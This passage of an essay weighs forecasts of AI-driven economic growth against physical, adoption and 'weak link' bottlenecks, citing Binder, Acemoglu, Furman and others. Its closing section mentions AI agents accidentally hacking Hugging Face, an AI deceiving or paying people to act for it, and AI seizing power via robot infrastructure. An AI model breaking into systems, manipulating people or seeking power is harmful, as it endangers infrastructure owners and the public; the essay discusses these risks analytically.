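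*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure with better data. The US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used these records to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced and machines did all the work. Output would double roughly every year, or in less than two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

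The change would start more slowly. The machine tools needed to make robots are scarce, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time. But he doesn't think a few tasks that only people can do would stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers.

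These calculations all assume that the problem LeCun points to has been solved. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Binder assumes that AI can do any remote job, and argues that such an AI could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He says current systems are not close to this.

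LeCun could agree with much of Binder's argument. If doing every remote job requires an animal's grasp of space and movement, AI will be unable to do some desk work until it acquires that grasp. The disagreement is over how it will do so. Engineers could build a machine with a cat's abilities first, as Zador and colleagues propose. Or AI that is already good at research could help work out how to control a robot. Cat-level skill would then arrive late, partly because of the abilities that were supposed to depend on it. Binder adds that hardware is not the main obstacle, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s.

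### Weak links and slow adoption

Several economists expect much slower change. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold the rest back "weak links". A company that finds a promising drug in an afternoon still has to wait for the clinical trials. As AI speeds up more tasks, the remaining slow ones increasingly determine how long the whole job takes, so AI could do most of the work in an economy for years without growth changing greatly.

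Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy must have more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. In his model of an economy with very capable AI, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People can then keep the supplementary jobs without slowing growth. Construction and mining look like bottlenecks, so how long they need human workers matters a great deal in this model.

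Companies may also take a long time to use what AI can already do. Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories because the supporting infrastructure wasn't there. Binder replies that such delays would postpone rapid growth but not prevent it, and that people have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. This is a good reply about software, but a factory that has to replace its machines and retrain its staff is closer to Narayanan's example.

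The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and employers would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15%, which would raise productivity on them by about 18% (1/0.85), and 18% of 4.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for AI slightly better than that of 2024, but objects that it leaves out everything AI will learn to do during those ten years. AI has already proved famous conjectures, which suggests that his objection is right.

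So far, though, the measured effects are closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to Barnett's. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), published in November, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The 0.3% figure measures spending on AI, much of it on physical construction, rather than what AI has produced.

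AI may have affected hiring more than output. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on companies with many jobs that AI could do, such as coding and routine writing. After the release of ChatGPT, these companies advertised about 19% fewer remote jobs, while the number advertised by other companies hardly changed. This fits the idea that AI affects remote work first, but it doesn't show that the companies produced more.

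These figures are weak evidence about what the bottleneck is. Output could be growing slowly because physical work limits it, because companies have been slow to adopt AI, or because AI still fails at much ordinary desk work. If AI's failures at desk work are the cause, better models could raise output quickly until physical work became the limit. If physical work is already the limit, better models would add little until they could direct people well or control robots.

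### Harms that need no body

An AI doesn't need a body to break into a computer system, so the physical limits of robots don't protect against such attacks. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* published an article on whether people should have foreseen that OpenAI would accidentally hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later investigated how the AI agents in the incident had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

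The bottleneck model doesn't apply well to this kind of harm, because destroying something can take far less physical work than producing it. Power stations, hospitals and factories are already connected to computer networks, so an intruder can cause physical damage through machines that others built. An AI could also deceive or pay people to act for it.

Some dangers do depend on physical skill. Davidson and Hadshar think that many of the ways AI might seize power involve control of new physical infrastructure, such as robot factories. If robots remain clumsy, an AI would still need people to run power stations and repair its computers. This dependence might delay the most extreme outcomes, but it would not prevent online theft, sabotage or fraud.
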